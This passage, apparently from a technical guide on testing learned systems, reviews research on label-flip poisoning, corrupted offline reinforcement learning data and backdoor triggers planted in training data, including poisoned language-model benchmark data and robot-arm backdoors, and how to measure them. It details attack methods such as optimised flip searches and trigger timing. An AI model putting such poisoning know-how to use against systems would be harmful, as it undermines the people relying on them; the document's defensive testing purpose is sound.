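They also analysed a simple regression that clips extreme values, and found that the exponent depended on the amount of data per parameter. In one version of the model, it was 1 with plenty of data and 1/2 with little. Clean examples dilute the poison everywhere when data is plentiful, but a single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects when data is scarce.

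These differences matter for extrapolation. Suppose a 10% poison rate adds 1 to the loss. At a 1% rate, the added loss would be 0.01 if the exponent is 2, 0.1 if it is 1, and 0.32 if it is 1/2. A company should therefore test the low rates it expects. Accuracy is even harder to extrapolate than loss because it can jump. In a leaf with 11 examples, the first five flips change no predictions and the sixth changes all of them.

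### Random and chosen flips against the same kind of learner

Xiao and colleagues compared random and chosen label flips. Their attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the learning method, and looks for the set of flips that maximises the SVM's error. Finding the best set is too hard in general, so they used four approximate searches. One looks for flips that rotate the boundary between the categories as far as possible. Another builds up groups of flips that do more damage together. For comparison, they also flipped the labels of random examples, of those nearest to the boundary and of those farthest from it.

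They ran the attacks on five public datasets, with 500 training examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four searches pushed the error to almost 50%, about as bad as tossing a coin, while the three simple methods hardly reached 30%. Flipping the labels of the farthest examples worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against SVMs with an RBF kernel. Leverage would explain the difference, because a distant example can move a straight boundary a long way, but its effect under an RBF kernel fades with distance.

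Taking medians doesn't necessarily stop such an attack. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers training in which a server combines many updates to a model. The attack chooses label flips to do the most harm when the server averages the updates. It remained damaging when the server instead took the median of each number, or left out extreme values before averaging. This is probably because the chosen flips produce updates that are harmful without being extreme, so the median doesn't exclude their effect. Random flips were consistently weaker.

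For random forests, the evidence comes from separate studies. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) flipped labels at random in four datasets. One was Musk2, where the task is to recognise molecules that smell of musk. Flipping 10% of its labels reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 88.4%, and flipping 35% reduced it to 69.5%. Corrupting the features instead, for example by setting them to zero, had little effect.

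Calzavara and colleagues chose the flips. Their attack, Timber, tries flipping each training label in turn, retrains only the parts of the trees that the flip could affect, and keeps the flip that costs the most accuracy. It repeats this until the budget runs out. A faster version accepts the first flip that does any harm. With a budget of 10% of the training set, the full attack reduced the forest's F1 score on Musk2 from 0.88 to 0.39, and the faster version reduced it to 0.34. (The F1 score combines the share of musks that the model finds with the share of its "musk" predictions that are correct.)

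Chosen flips did far more damage than random ones in these results, but the studies differed in other ways that make the comparison unfair. Anisetti and colleagues balanced the two categories and measured accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues left the categories unbalanced, used small forests of at most 15 trees and let the attacker flip labels only in the positive category, musks. The full public dataset has only 1,017 musks among 6,598 examples. If they used all of it, a budget of 10% of the training set was enough to flip about 65% of the musk labels, and flipping that many musk labels at random would probably do great harm too. They left random flips out of their results because these performed poorly, so it is hard to separate the effect of the careful search from the effect of targeting one category. A simpler attack that used no information about the model reduced the score to 0.49, which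 suggests that the targeting accounts for much of the damage.

The two studies also tested similar defences, and random flips were again easier to defend against. Anisetti and colleagues split the training data among 21 forests and combined their votes. With 20% of the Musk2 labels flipped at random, this defence reduced the loss of accuracy from 7.6 points to 0.7, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. Calzavara and colleagues also trained many models on parts of the data, which weakened their attack but didn't stop it.

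### What a tester can infer from random errors alone

An attacker with enough access to change the same number of examples could reproduce any set of random errors, so the damage from random errors is a lower bound on the damage the attacker could do. If the delivery robot fails its test with 2% of the labels flipped at random, someone who can flip 2% of the labels could also make it fail, and the company can conclude this without running a computationally intensive attack. If the robot passes, the company has some evidence that it tolerates accidental errors of that kind, but very little evidence about how it would handle an attack.

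The company also shouldn't use a random test to choose the method that best resists attack. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) compared several methods under simple label flipping. SVMs and a basic neural network held up best, and a random forest did worst. In Khan and Abusaqer's test, the forest lost the least accuracy and the linear SVM lost much more, so the ranking can change even between two simple tests. The 2025 paper suggests the neural network for settings where attacks are likely, but it leaves targeted flips to future work. Xiao and colleagues reduced the accuracy of SVMs, which did well in the 2025 comparison, to the level of guessing. None of these studies ranks several methods under both random and optimised flips on the same data, so they can't show how often the same method is the most robust to both.

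A few targeted tests take hardly more effort than a random one. To simulate the dishonest annotator, the company can train one policy with 2,000 records flipped at random among the stops and another with all 2,000 flips on stops for cyclists, then compare how often each policy stops for cyclists. For a linear model, it can flip the labels of the examples farthest from the decision boundary. Both targeted tests flip as many labels as the random one, so any extra damage beyond the variation between training runs comes from the choice of examples.

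A full search takes much longer. Calzavara and colleagues calculate that a simple step-by-step search for 500 flips among 5,000 examples could mean training 2.5 million trees. On a spam dataset, retraining only the affected parts cut the search from almost seven hours to about three, and the faster version of Timber took 15 minutes. On Musk2, the faster version also did more damage than the full one, so the full search had missed the worst set of flips. An optimised attack, like random errors, therefore gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, though usually a much higher one.

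## Testing policies trained on recorded decisions

A wrong record can do more harm in offline reinforcement learning than a wrong label does in training a classifier. The wrong label is one bad example, but many offline reinforcement learning methods use one record to estimate the value of another, so an error can spread between records. How far it spreads depends on the method and on which part of the record is wrong.

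### Where a wrong record enters each method

Behaviour cloning uses only the state s and action a from each transition (s, a, r, s′). If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the average of (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the policy's output. The best output is then the average recorded action for that state, so random errors in the actions mostly cancel out. Wrong rewards r and next states s′ do no harm because the algorithm ignores them. But without rewards, it can't distinguish good drivers from bad ones, so the policy learns to imitate both.

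Other methods use the rewards to judge actions. They estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s), the value of the state as a whole. To do this they use *bootstrapping*, which means training Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γV(s′)

The target is the recorded reward plus γ times the algorithm's estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point per metre, moves at 1 metre a second and saves ten records a second, with γ = 0.99. On a clear pavement it earns 0.1 points per step, so each state is worth about 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, and the target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10. If a fault replaces the next state with one in which a pedestrian is directly in front of the wheels, worth perhaps −900, the target becomes −891. This lowers Q(s, a) and therefore V(s), which is part of the target for the previous step. If no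 other records correct the error, 37% of it remains 100 steps earlier (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Choosing the action with the highest Q is risky in offline learning, because Q is only a guess for actions that nobody recorded, and the policy will tend to pick actions whose Q is overestimated. *Pessimistic* methods lower those estimates. EDAC and MSG train an ensemble of Q-functions and use a low estimate from the ensemble, since its members tend to disagree about unfamiliar actions. CQL lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions directly. The policy still picks the actions with the highest Q, so wrong targets can lead it to actions that no driver took.

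*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never evaluates unrecorded actions. It trains Q towards the usual target, then trains V on the recorded actions with a lopsided squared loss. In the experiments below, an error counts 0.7 when Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 0.3 when it is below, so V settles somewhat above the average value of the recorded actions. The policy then learns by cloning, with each record weighted by

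e^(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

With β = 3, an action valued 0.5 points above V gets a weight of 4.5, and one valued 0.5 points below V gets 0.22. A wrong reward or next state can change these weights, but the policy still copies recorded actions.

*Decision Transformer* does not use bootstrapping. It processes a recording as a sequence, much as a language model processes text, and learns to predict the next action from the last few steps. Its input for each step is the state, the action and the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the recording. In operation, the engineer sets a high return-to-go, and the model outputs the kind of action that preceded high returns in the data. One wrong reward changes the return-to-go of every earlier step in the recording. A wrong state does less harm than in the other methods, because the model can partly compensate by using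 the rest of the history.

### Seven methods on three walking tasks

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on three simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper). The training data came from a policy that was still learning, so it mixed clumsy and fairly good behaviour. They corrupted 30% of the transitions at a scale of 1, one element at a time, using their own corruption method. They trained each method for three million steps with four random seeds and tested the policies in a clean simulator.

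They report the *normalised score*,

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100, but scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. The table gives averages over the three tasks and four corrupted elements. Degradation is relative to the same method's score with clean data.

| Method | Score, random corruption | Degradation | Score, adversarial corruption | Degradation |
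|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| SQL (a relative of IQL) | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| RIQL (their improved IQL) | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

(One figure looks like a mistake. CQL's random results imply a clean score of about 61, and a fall from 61 to 26.6 is 57%, not 66.8%.)

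Ranking the methods by degradation alone would put behaviour cloning first, although IQL scored almost twice as much under random corruption, even after losing 31%. Behaviour cloning's clean score was already low, at about 24. Half of the tests (six) couldn't affect it because it doesn't use rewards or next states, and including them brings its average degradation closer to zero. Adversarial corruption of the actions halved its average score to 11.6.

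Ranking by clean performance would be no better. EDAC averaged about 75 with clean data (calculated from the percentages), ahead of all the others, but did no better than behaviour cloning with corrupted data.

The averages also don't show how much the ranking depends on which element is corrupted. The next table gives the random corruption results for each element, averaged over the three robots, and adds Decision Transformer, which Yang and colleagues tested separately.

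| Corrupted element | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Decision Transformer | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 51.1 | 39.4 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 20.7 | 72.7 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Next states | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 57.6 |

EDAC was the best method when the actions were wrong but was nearly useless when the states were wrong. Perhaps it tolerates wrong actions because its policy never has to copy them. Decision Transformer showed the opposite pattern. Its scores for states and next states are identical because it stores each state only once. A company that knows its distance sensor is unreliable but trusts its record of the drivers' commands should therefore look at the first row rather than the average.

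To find out why IQL held up better than the ensembles, Yang and colleagues tested several variants of it on Hopper and Walker2d, with 10% of each element corrupted. When they kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to choose the action with the highest Q, the score fell almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning. Removing the asymmetric loss for V while keeping the weighted cloning lowered the score much less. The cloning step therefore appears to provide most of the protection.

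They also prove an upper limit on IQL's loss. Apart from ordinary learning errors, the limit is

2R / (1 − γ)² × √(Mζ/N)

where R is the largest possible reward, ζ the total amount of corruption, N the number of records, and M a number that grows when the data covers the policy's behaviour poorly. The limit shrinks towards zero if corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. It is of little use for a fixed rate such as 30%, though. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 20,000R, while no policy can earn more than 100R in total. The limit therefore rules nothing out unless Mζ/N is below 0.000025. The experiments are much better evidence for IQL's robustness than the theorem is.

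### An adversarial label does not mean the worst case

CQL scored 42.8 on Hopper with randomly corrupted states and 78.0 with adversarially corrupted states. The gap is about five times the spread between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Across the seven methods and three robots, adversarial corruption of states did less harm than random corruption in 17 of 21 comparisons, while adversarial corruption of actions did more harm than random corruption in all 21. For example, when the corruption was adversarial rather than random, IQL's average fell from 63.3 to 31.0 with corrupted actions but rose slightly, from 33.5 to 34.4, with corrupted states.

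The reason is probably that the attack searches for states and actions that a separate EDAC agent rates poorly, without measuring how badly a new policy will perform after training on them. For actions, this still seems to harm the new policy, because several of the methods copy the bad actions the search finds. But a state with a low estimated value may be one that a walking robot rarely reaches, in which case learning the wrong thing about it does little harm. Random noise is more likely to produce states that resemble ordinary ones.

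The adversarial version of reward corruption multiplies the selected rewards by −1, with no search involved, while the random version replaces them with values from −30 to 30. A normal reward in these tasks is only a few points per step, so the random change is usually much larger. Excluding behaviour cloning, the random version did more harm in 11 of 18 comparisons.

A tester should therefore run both versions and keep the lower score for each setting.

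### Why wrong next states do so much damage

IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper when next states were corrupted and 69.7 when rewards were. Yang and colleagues trace the difference to the targets r + γV(s′). A moderate change to a robot's joint angles can turn a stable posture into a fall, or into a posture the robot could never reach, where V is only a guess. Most targets then change a little and a few change enormously, so their distribution has *heavy tails*.

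*Kurtosis* is a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and rises sharply when there are a few extreme values. Yang and colleagues calculated it for 2,048 targets after training. Corrupted next states raised it significantly, while corrupted rewards had little effect on the distribution's shape. Datasets with heavier tails generally led to lower scores.

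Heavy tails are a problem because Q is normally trained with a squared loss, which fits it to the mean of its targets. Suppose ten records describe the delivery robot taking the same action on the same clear pavement. Nine have a target of 10 and the tenth has a target of −890. The mean is (9 × 10 − 890)/10 = −80, so Q would assign driving along a clear pavement a negative value, as if it were dangerous.

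The *Huber loss* limits the influence of each record. For an error x and a chosen threshold δ, it is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

A record's pull on the estimate Q grows with its distance from Q up to the threshold δ, then stays constant. With δ = 1, the nine good records balance the bad one when 9 × (10 − Q) = 1, which gives Q = 9.89 and reduces the error from 90 points to 0.11. Like a median, the Huber loss still fails if most of the records for a situation are wrong in the same way.

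RIQL adds the Huber loss to IQL, rescales every state variable to the same mean and spread, and changes how IQL combines the estimates of its Q-functions. Standard IQL trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller estimate. The two tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so taking the smaller value reduces the weight of those records when the policy copies them. With heavy-tailed targets, however, the smaller estimate feeds into the next target, which lowers the next estimate, and the values can diverge towards minus infinity. RIQL instead trains three or five Q-functions and uses a low quantile, such as the value a quarter of the way up the sorted list.

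With these changes, the average score with corrupted next states rose from 18.6 to 57.6. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four elements and removed one change at a time, removing the Huber loss hurt performance the most. The rescaling helped with every kind of corruption, while the quantile mainly helped with wrong states and actions.

Part of RIQL's lead may come from tuning. Yang and colleagues chose its threshold, quantile and number of Q-functions separately for each robot and each corrupted element, while IQL kept β = 3 and the 0.7 weight throughout. A company with a faulty log doesn't know which element is wrong, so it would have to use one compromise setting. The settings that Yang and colleagues found worked well when all four elements were corrupted would be a sensible starting point.

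The quality of the recordings also matters. On a second dataset, where half of the data came from an expert, behaviour cloning averaged 69.3 under the same random corruption. That was ahead of CQL (64.2) and not far behind IQL (81.5), while RIQL averaged 95.3. In a set of maze tasks where the robot gets a reward only at the goal, cloning scored 0 in every test, compared with 19.4 for IQL and 34.5 for RIQL. The delivery company's log comes from trained drivers, so it is more like the half-expert dataset than the maze tasks, and cloning would be a serious candidate.

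### Why wrong rewards can do little harm

Wrong rewards did less damage to IQL than wrong states or next states, partly because random reward errors can shrink the average reward without changing which policy is best. The random replacements average zero, so if 30% of the rewards are wrong, the average recorded reward for an action is 0.7r, where r is the true reward. Even reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards leaves an average of 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. These errors make the estimates noisier, but with enough data they don't favour the wrong policy. Errors that depend on the situation can favour the wrong policy however much data there is. For example, if the robot's contact sensor never registers bicycles, the log contains no penalty for hitting one.

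Some methods can do well even when every reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced all the rewards in dozens of datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods, including IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer. On several datasets, policies trained on the wrong rewards did better than behaviour cloning, and a few did better than policies trained on the correct rewards.

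Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. They illustrate it with a small grid where an agent must reach a key without touching lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches lava. A pessimistic method assumes the worst about situations the data doesn't cover, so it prefers behaviour that keeps the agent in situations the data does cover for as long as possible. The longest recordings are the ones that reach the key, where the agent can stay forever. The pessimistic agent therefore reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while behaviour cloning failed. Li and colleagues call this preference a *survival instinct*, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method can find a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data is biased in a helpful direction.

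The bias isn't always present. In the HalfCheetah data, every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality, and policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. The mixed recordings of Hopper and Walker2d, which Yang and colleagues also used, contain many different ways to stay upright, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true ones. So the arithmetic above probably explains Yang and colleagues' results better than the bias does.

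The bias can also favor bad behavior. Suppose the delivery company's recordings end when the robot completes a delivery but continue for hours when it gets stuck. Unless the log marks those endings as successes, a pessimistic method could learn that getting stuck is the safest option.

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. If the control policies score nearly as well as the normal one, the dataset can't show whether a method copes with wrong rewards, because the task hardly requires any. They measure this with the ratio

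J\* / (J\* − J_worst)

where J\* is the estimated best possible score and J_worst is the lowest of the three scores with zero, random and negated rewards. If the best possible score is 100, a worst score of 80 gives a ratio of 5 and a worst score of 50 gives 2. A high ratio means that the data does most of the work. For the delivery company, the control costs three extra training runs per seed, and it is worth doing before anyone spends money on checking rewards.

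### Small datasets and Robust Decision Transformer

Yang and colleagues had between 200,000 and 400,000 transitions for each robot. Data from real robots is often scarcer, and Xu and colleagues found that having less data changes the ranking. They kept only 10% of the walking recordings and added two groups of tasks. In one, a robot arm works in a simulated kitchen, and in the other, a robot hand opens doors, hammers nails and moves objects. The policy has 50 expert recordings for each of the hand tasks. The table gives average scores under random corruption of the states, actions or rewards, at the same rate and scale as before.

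| Training data | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 10% of the recordings | 9.1 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| Kitchen, all recordings | 25.3 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 47.3 |
| Robot hand, 1% of the expert recordings | 58.9 | 38.9 | 80.6 | 98.2 |
| Average | 31.1 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 |

RIQL, which won the earlier comparison, scored below plain behaviour cloning on average, entirely because of its results on the robot hand. The recordings there showed expert behaviour, so there was little to gain from judging which actions were better. Decision Transformer beat both methods on average without any special protection against corruption. These averages compare final scores rather than how far each method's score dropped, so some of the gaps may have existed before any corruption.

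Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer makes three main changes. During training, it randomly blanks out 10 or 20% of the numbers in the model's internal representation of each input, so that the model doesn't depend too much on any one of them. It also gives each recorded action a weight of e^(−βd²), where d is the model's current error on that action. With β = 1, an action the model misses by 0.1 keeps 99% of its weight, and one it misses by 2 keeps less than 2%. Finally, from halfway through training, it replaces actions whose errors are extreme outliers with the model's own predictions. The model also learns to predict rewards, and the last two changes apply to them too.

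The gain was largest for adversarial corruption of actions, where the average score rose from 22.1 to 45.3. Corrupted states were harder to handle, partly because the method cannot correct them, and its scores fell at high rates of state corruption.

As with boosting, a correct but unusual record can produce a large error. If the log contains only a handful of emergency stops, the method could ignore them or overwrite them with "continue". Like ITBoost, it would probably miss the shifted timestamps. Before using this method, the company should list the records the method would replace and have someone look at a sample.

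Xu and colleagues also gave the method some help that a real user wouldn't have. They turned on action correction only in the tests with corrupted actions, and reward correction only in the tests with corrupted rewards. They did use the same settings for a whole group of tasks, which is fairer than tuning for each one.

With all the walking data, the differences were much smaller. Robust Decision Transformer averaged 53.3, Decision Transformer 48.9 and RIQL 47.0, and RIQL was the best of the three when the actions or rewards were wrong. Xu and colleagues note that RIQL may not have finished learning, since they trained it for one million steps, while Yang and colleagues trained it for three million. So the company should compare methods using the amount of data it has itself, and train each method for long enough.

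### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent work by He and colleagues tested policies that keep learning after deployment. They trained policies on corrupted walking data, then let them practise in the simulator and corrupted half of the new recordings. After this practice, RIQL's average score fell from 58.4 to 54.9, and its score on Hopper with corrupted states fell from 78.3 to 29.2.

They attribute this to heavy tails in the policy itself. Corruption spreads small probabilities over many bad actions. This does little harm in an ordinary test, where the policy takes its most likely action, but an exploring policy samples actions according to their probabilities, so it will sometimes take the bad ones. RIQL's policies had heavier tails than IQL's, even though RIQL's Huber loss protects its value estimates against heavy tails.

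The RPEX method freezes the original policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step both propose an action, and RPEX chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the higher Q. It also penalises actions with below-average value, most heavily those the policy itself would rarely take. Starting from the same 58.4, RPEX reached 75.2. An existing method that keeps the frozen policy but lacks the penalty reached 66.6, so more than half of the improvement over plain RIQL came from keeping the old policy available. A delivery company can easily adopt that part by keeping the previous policy and testing it beside each retrained one.

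Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, change the training procedure without changing the algorithm. Before each update of V, their optimiser moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original parameters. This steers training towards solutions where small changes in the parameters have little effect on the loss. They expect such solutions to depend less on individual corrupted records. They tested corrupted states and a mixture of corrupted elements, with three seeds. The average score for IQL rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption.

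The results for RIQL are less convincing. Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent, but RIQL got worse in four of their twelve tests, including a fall from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper. They also chose the length of the trial move separately for each robot and each type of corruption, random or adversarial. IQL improved in all twelve tests, and the technique requires no change to the rest of the algorithm, so it is worth trying with IQL.

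In *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026), the policy generates several candidate actions for each state during training. The recorded action attracts all of them, they repel one another, and the value estimates pull them towards better actions. The repulsion stops the candidates from collapsing onto a single action, which may be wrong. Houssaini and colleagues replaced 20, 30 or 40% of the recorded actions in two tasks with random ones. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, their method had the highest success rate at every level of corruption. In a maze, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at 20 and 30%, but theirs did better at 40%.

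They made this change in the rule that collects the data. If the simulated robot carried out the random actions, the records accurately show what happened next. The test would then measure how well a method copes with clumsy demonstrations. That is useful to know, but it wouldn't predict how the method copes with corruption, such as a log that records a different action from the one the robot took.

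Nobody can rank all these methods by combining the published scores, because the same method gets very different results in different papers. The table shows RIQL's scores from four papers, all under random corruption of 30% of the states in the full walking data.

| Experiment | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 27.3 | 28.4 | 62.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 19.9 | 14.2 | 34.0 |
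| He and colleagues, before further practice | 19.7 | 32.2 | 78.3 |
| Xu and Chen | 26.0 | 30.5 | 44.1 |

On Hopper, the highest score is more than twice the lowest. This is partly because the first three groups trained for different numbers of steps (three, one and two million), and because Xu and colleagues store each state once, so a wrong state does damage in two places. Decision Transformer's scores vary even more. With corrupted actions, it averaged 20.7 in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 52.4 in those of Xu and colleagues, who had first tested how its size and history length affected its robustness. These differences are larger than most of the improvements the newer papers report. The delivery company should use the papers to draw up a shortlist, then train each method on the same log, with the same corruption and tuning effort.

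## Testing for hidden triggers planted in training data

Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor barely changed their random forest's accuracy on ordinary images, and a supplier's backdoor could be just as hard to notice in the delivery robot. A backdoor test has to include the trigger, such as the patterned bag, and a clean model for comparison.

### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

Most examples in a poisoned training set are clean, and the model learns its normal task from them. From the few poisoned examples, it learns a different response to inputs that contain the trigger. This hardly interferes with the normal task because the different response applies only when the trigger is present. If the trigger is a bag that appears at one crossing in 10,000, a backdoor that works every time lowers the share of correct stops by at most 0.01 percentage points.

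In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained policies to copy an expert in a simulated car race. They added a small red square to 5% of the images in which the expert pressed the gas, or 2.3% of all images. They left all the expert's recorded actions unchanged, which makes this a clean-label attack. A policy trained on this data averaged 839 points per race, compared with 841 for a clean policy. But it pressed the gas on 96% of images with the square, while the clean policy did so on 31%.

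Poisoned data can raise a model's test score, so developers might choose to train on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned data connected with language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Training on this data improved results in all 30 combinations of task, model family and attack scenario, and the backdoors worked on 82 to 100% of new inputs with the trigger. In one scenario, the developer used a language model to write new examples based on the poisoned ones, then discarded any that closely resembled the test questions. The backdoors still worked on at least 90% of inputs. So the delivery company shouldn't trust a supplier's recordings just because they improve the robot's test score.

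### The four-way test

A backdoor test compares two models, each with and without the trigger:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean data | Normal performance | Whether the trigger disturbs a clean model |
| Model trained on poisoned data | Whether poisoning harms ordinary use | The trigger and the poisoning together |

For each model, the tester measures how much the score drops when the trigger is added. The effect of the backdoor is the poisoned model's drop minus the clean model's drop.

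In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera took all four measurements on a real robot arm. The arm had 30 seconds to follow a written instruction to pick up a toy brick and put it on a black square. Its vision-language-action model learned from 320 recordings of a human operator. Bühler and Schutera made each poisoned recording from a clean one by adding the word "!Imperio" to the start of the instruction and replacing every movement with the same fixed position. They trained one model on the clean recordings alone, one with a single poisoned recording added, and one with three added.

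Each model had 30 trials with normal instructions and 90 with the trigger word, which appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end of the instruction.

| Poisoned recordings | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger | Drop | Drop beyond the clean model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% | 22 points | |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% | 43 points | 21 points |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% | 50 points | 28 points |

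The trigger word alone nearly halved the clean model's success rate, to 27.8%. The loss caused by the single poisoned recording should be measured from that rate, which makes it 21 points. A tester who hadn't tried the trigger word on the clean model would attribute a loss of 43 points to the recording. If the trials are independent, the 21-point loss is 3.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence that the word disturbs the clean model is weaker, at 2.2 standard errors, because there were only 30 trials without it.

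The clean model's reaction to the trigger also limits how large a backdoor effect the test can measure. If the word alone reduces the success rate to 27.8%, a backdoor can reduce it by at most another 27.8 points. Testers who can choose the trigger should first try several on the clean model and pick one that has little effect.

The model trained with three poisoned recordings failed in all 90 trials with the trigger, so its true success rate with the trigger is at most about 3.3% at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to that model under similar conditions, because Bühler and Schutera trained just one model at each poisoning level.

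The claim that poisoning left normal behaviour unaffected is less certain. For 15 successes in 30 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 33% to 67%. Two models tested this way would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a loss of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

A second measure showed that the two poisoned models failed in different ways. Bühler and Schutera compared each model's predicted joint positions with 80 recordings kept out of training and converted the error to a scale on which 1 is best. The model with one poisoned recording scored 0.94 with the trigger, the same as without it, although the arm hardly ever finished the task. The arm still moved roughly as it should but was too imprecise, and a test on recordings alone would have missed this failure. With three poisoned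 recordings, the score fell to 0.17, because the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there.

The experiment doesn't show whether one poisoned recording taught the model this particular word or made it more sensitive to any strange word. Adding a third column to the four-way table, for inputs with a similar but different trigger, would help to answer that. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines *near-trigger accuracy* as the share of such inputs on which a model behaves normally. For the delivery robot, the tester could bring a plain bag and one with a slightly different pattern.

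### What counts as a successful attack

The term "attack success rate" has different meanings in different studies of robot models. *SilentDrift* (2026) defines it as the poisoned model's relative loss of success when the trigger appears:

(success without the trigger − success with the trigger) / success without the trigger

This calculation gives (50 − 27.8)/50 = 44% for the clean model of the robot arm, although nobody has attacked that model. It gives 87% with one poisoned recording and 100% with three.

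Other studies count every failed task with the trigger as a successful attack. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the starting position of a robot arm as the trigger and poisoned 10% of the recordings. In five real tasks with five models, the arm failed in 90 to 98% of trials that began from the trigger position. The main results don't include the clean models' failure rates from that position, which matter because an unusual starting position could make any model fail.

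In one simulated test, a poisoned model succeeded in 48.3% of trials without the trigger, so it failed in 51.7%. Its attack success rate was 45.7%. If that rate counts every failure with the trigger present, the model failed less often with the trigger than without it, and the test provides no evidence of a working backdoor.

Counting how often the robot does what the attacker wanted is more informative than counting how often it fails its instructed task. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted backdoors meant to make a robot pick up a trigger object and put it on a plate, whatever the instruction says. In one set of simulated tasks, an older attack made the robot fail its instructed task in 94.2% of trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. It often approached the trigger object and then failed at a later stage, such as releasing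 or placing it.

In their simulations, Huang and colleagues also measured how often clean models failed with the trigger object in view. The average was between 6 and 32%, depending on the model, compared with 89 to 99% after their own attack. The backdoor therefore very likely caused most of the failures.

Their test on a real arm lacks this comparison. The training data had 200 clean and two poisoned recordings for each of four tasks. When the trigger object, a blue cup, was in view, the arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials and completed the attacker's task, putting the cup on the plate, in 46. The clean model failed in 30 of 80 trials even without the cup, so the backdoor may not have caused all 72 failures. The 46 completions are better evidence of the backdoor, because a clean model would rarely put the cup on the plate by accident.

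The poisoning rate in these experiments was only 1%, but the attacker also controlled how the model was trained, which a supplier who only sells recordings cannot do. At the same poisoning rate, the new method completed the attacker's task in 78% of simulated trials, compared with about 15% for older attacks that used fixed triggers and ordinary training. The delivery company should therefore run its usual training program on the poisoned data to find out what the supplier could do.

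### When the trigger appears

For a system that acts continuously, the damage also depends on when the trigger appears. If the patterned bag makes the delivery robot output "continue", it changes nothing on a clear pavement, where "continue" is already correct. About 90% of the log consists of such moments, so a tester needs to show the bag when the robot should stop, because showing it at random times will mostly reveal nothing.

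Kalra and colleagues measured how much the timing of the trigger can matter. They allowed an attacker to show the red square in 100 images per race. The poisoned policy averaged 833 points without the square and 795 when it appeared at random moments. When the square appeared only at moments when the policy was almost certain of an action other than pressing the gas, such as turning in a sharp bend, the average fell to about −4,700 points, although scores varied widely between races. With a less conspicuous square of random-looking pixels, the score fell from 858 to 842 at random moments and to 577 at chosen ones.

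One wrong action in a bend can take the car off the track and lead to further errors, so the share of triggered images on which a policy takes the attacker's chosen action is a poor measure of the harm. The company needs to measure how the robot responds to the bag and what happens afterwards, with the bag shown at the kerb as well as on an empty pavement.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

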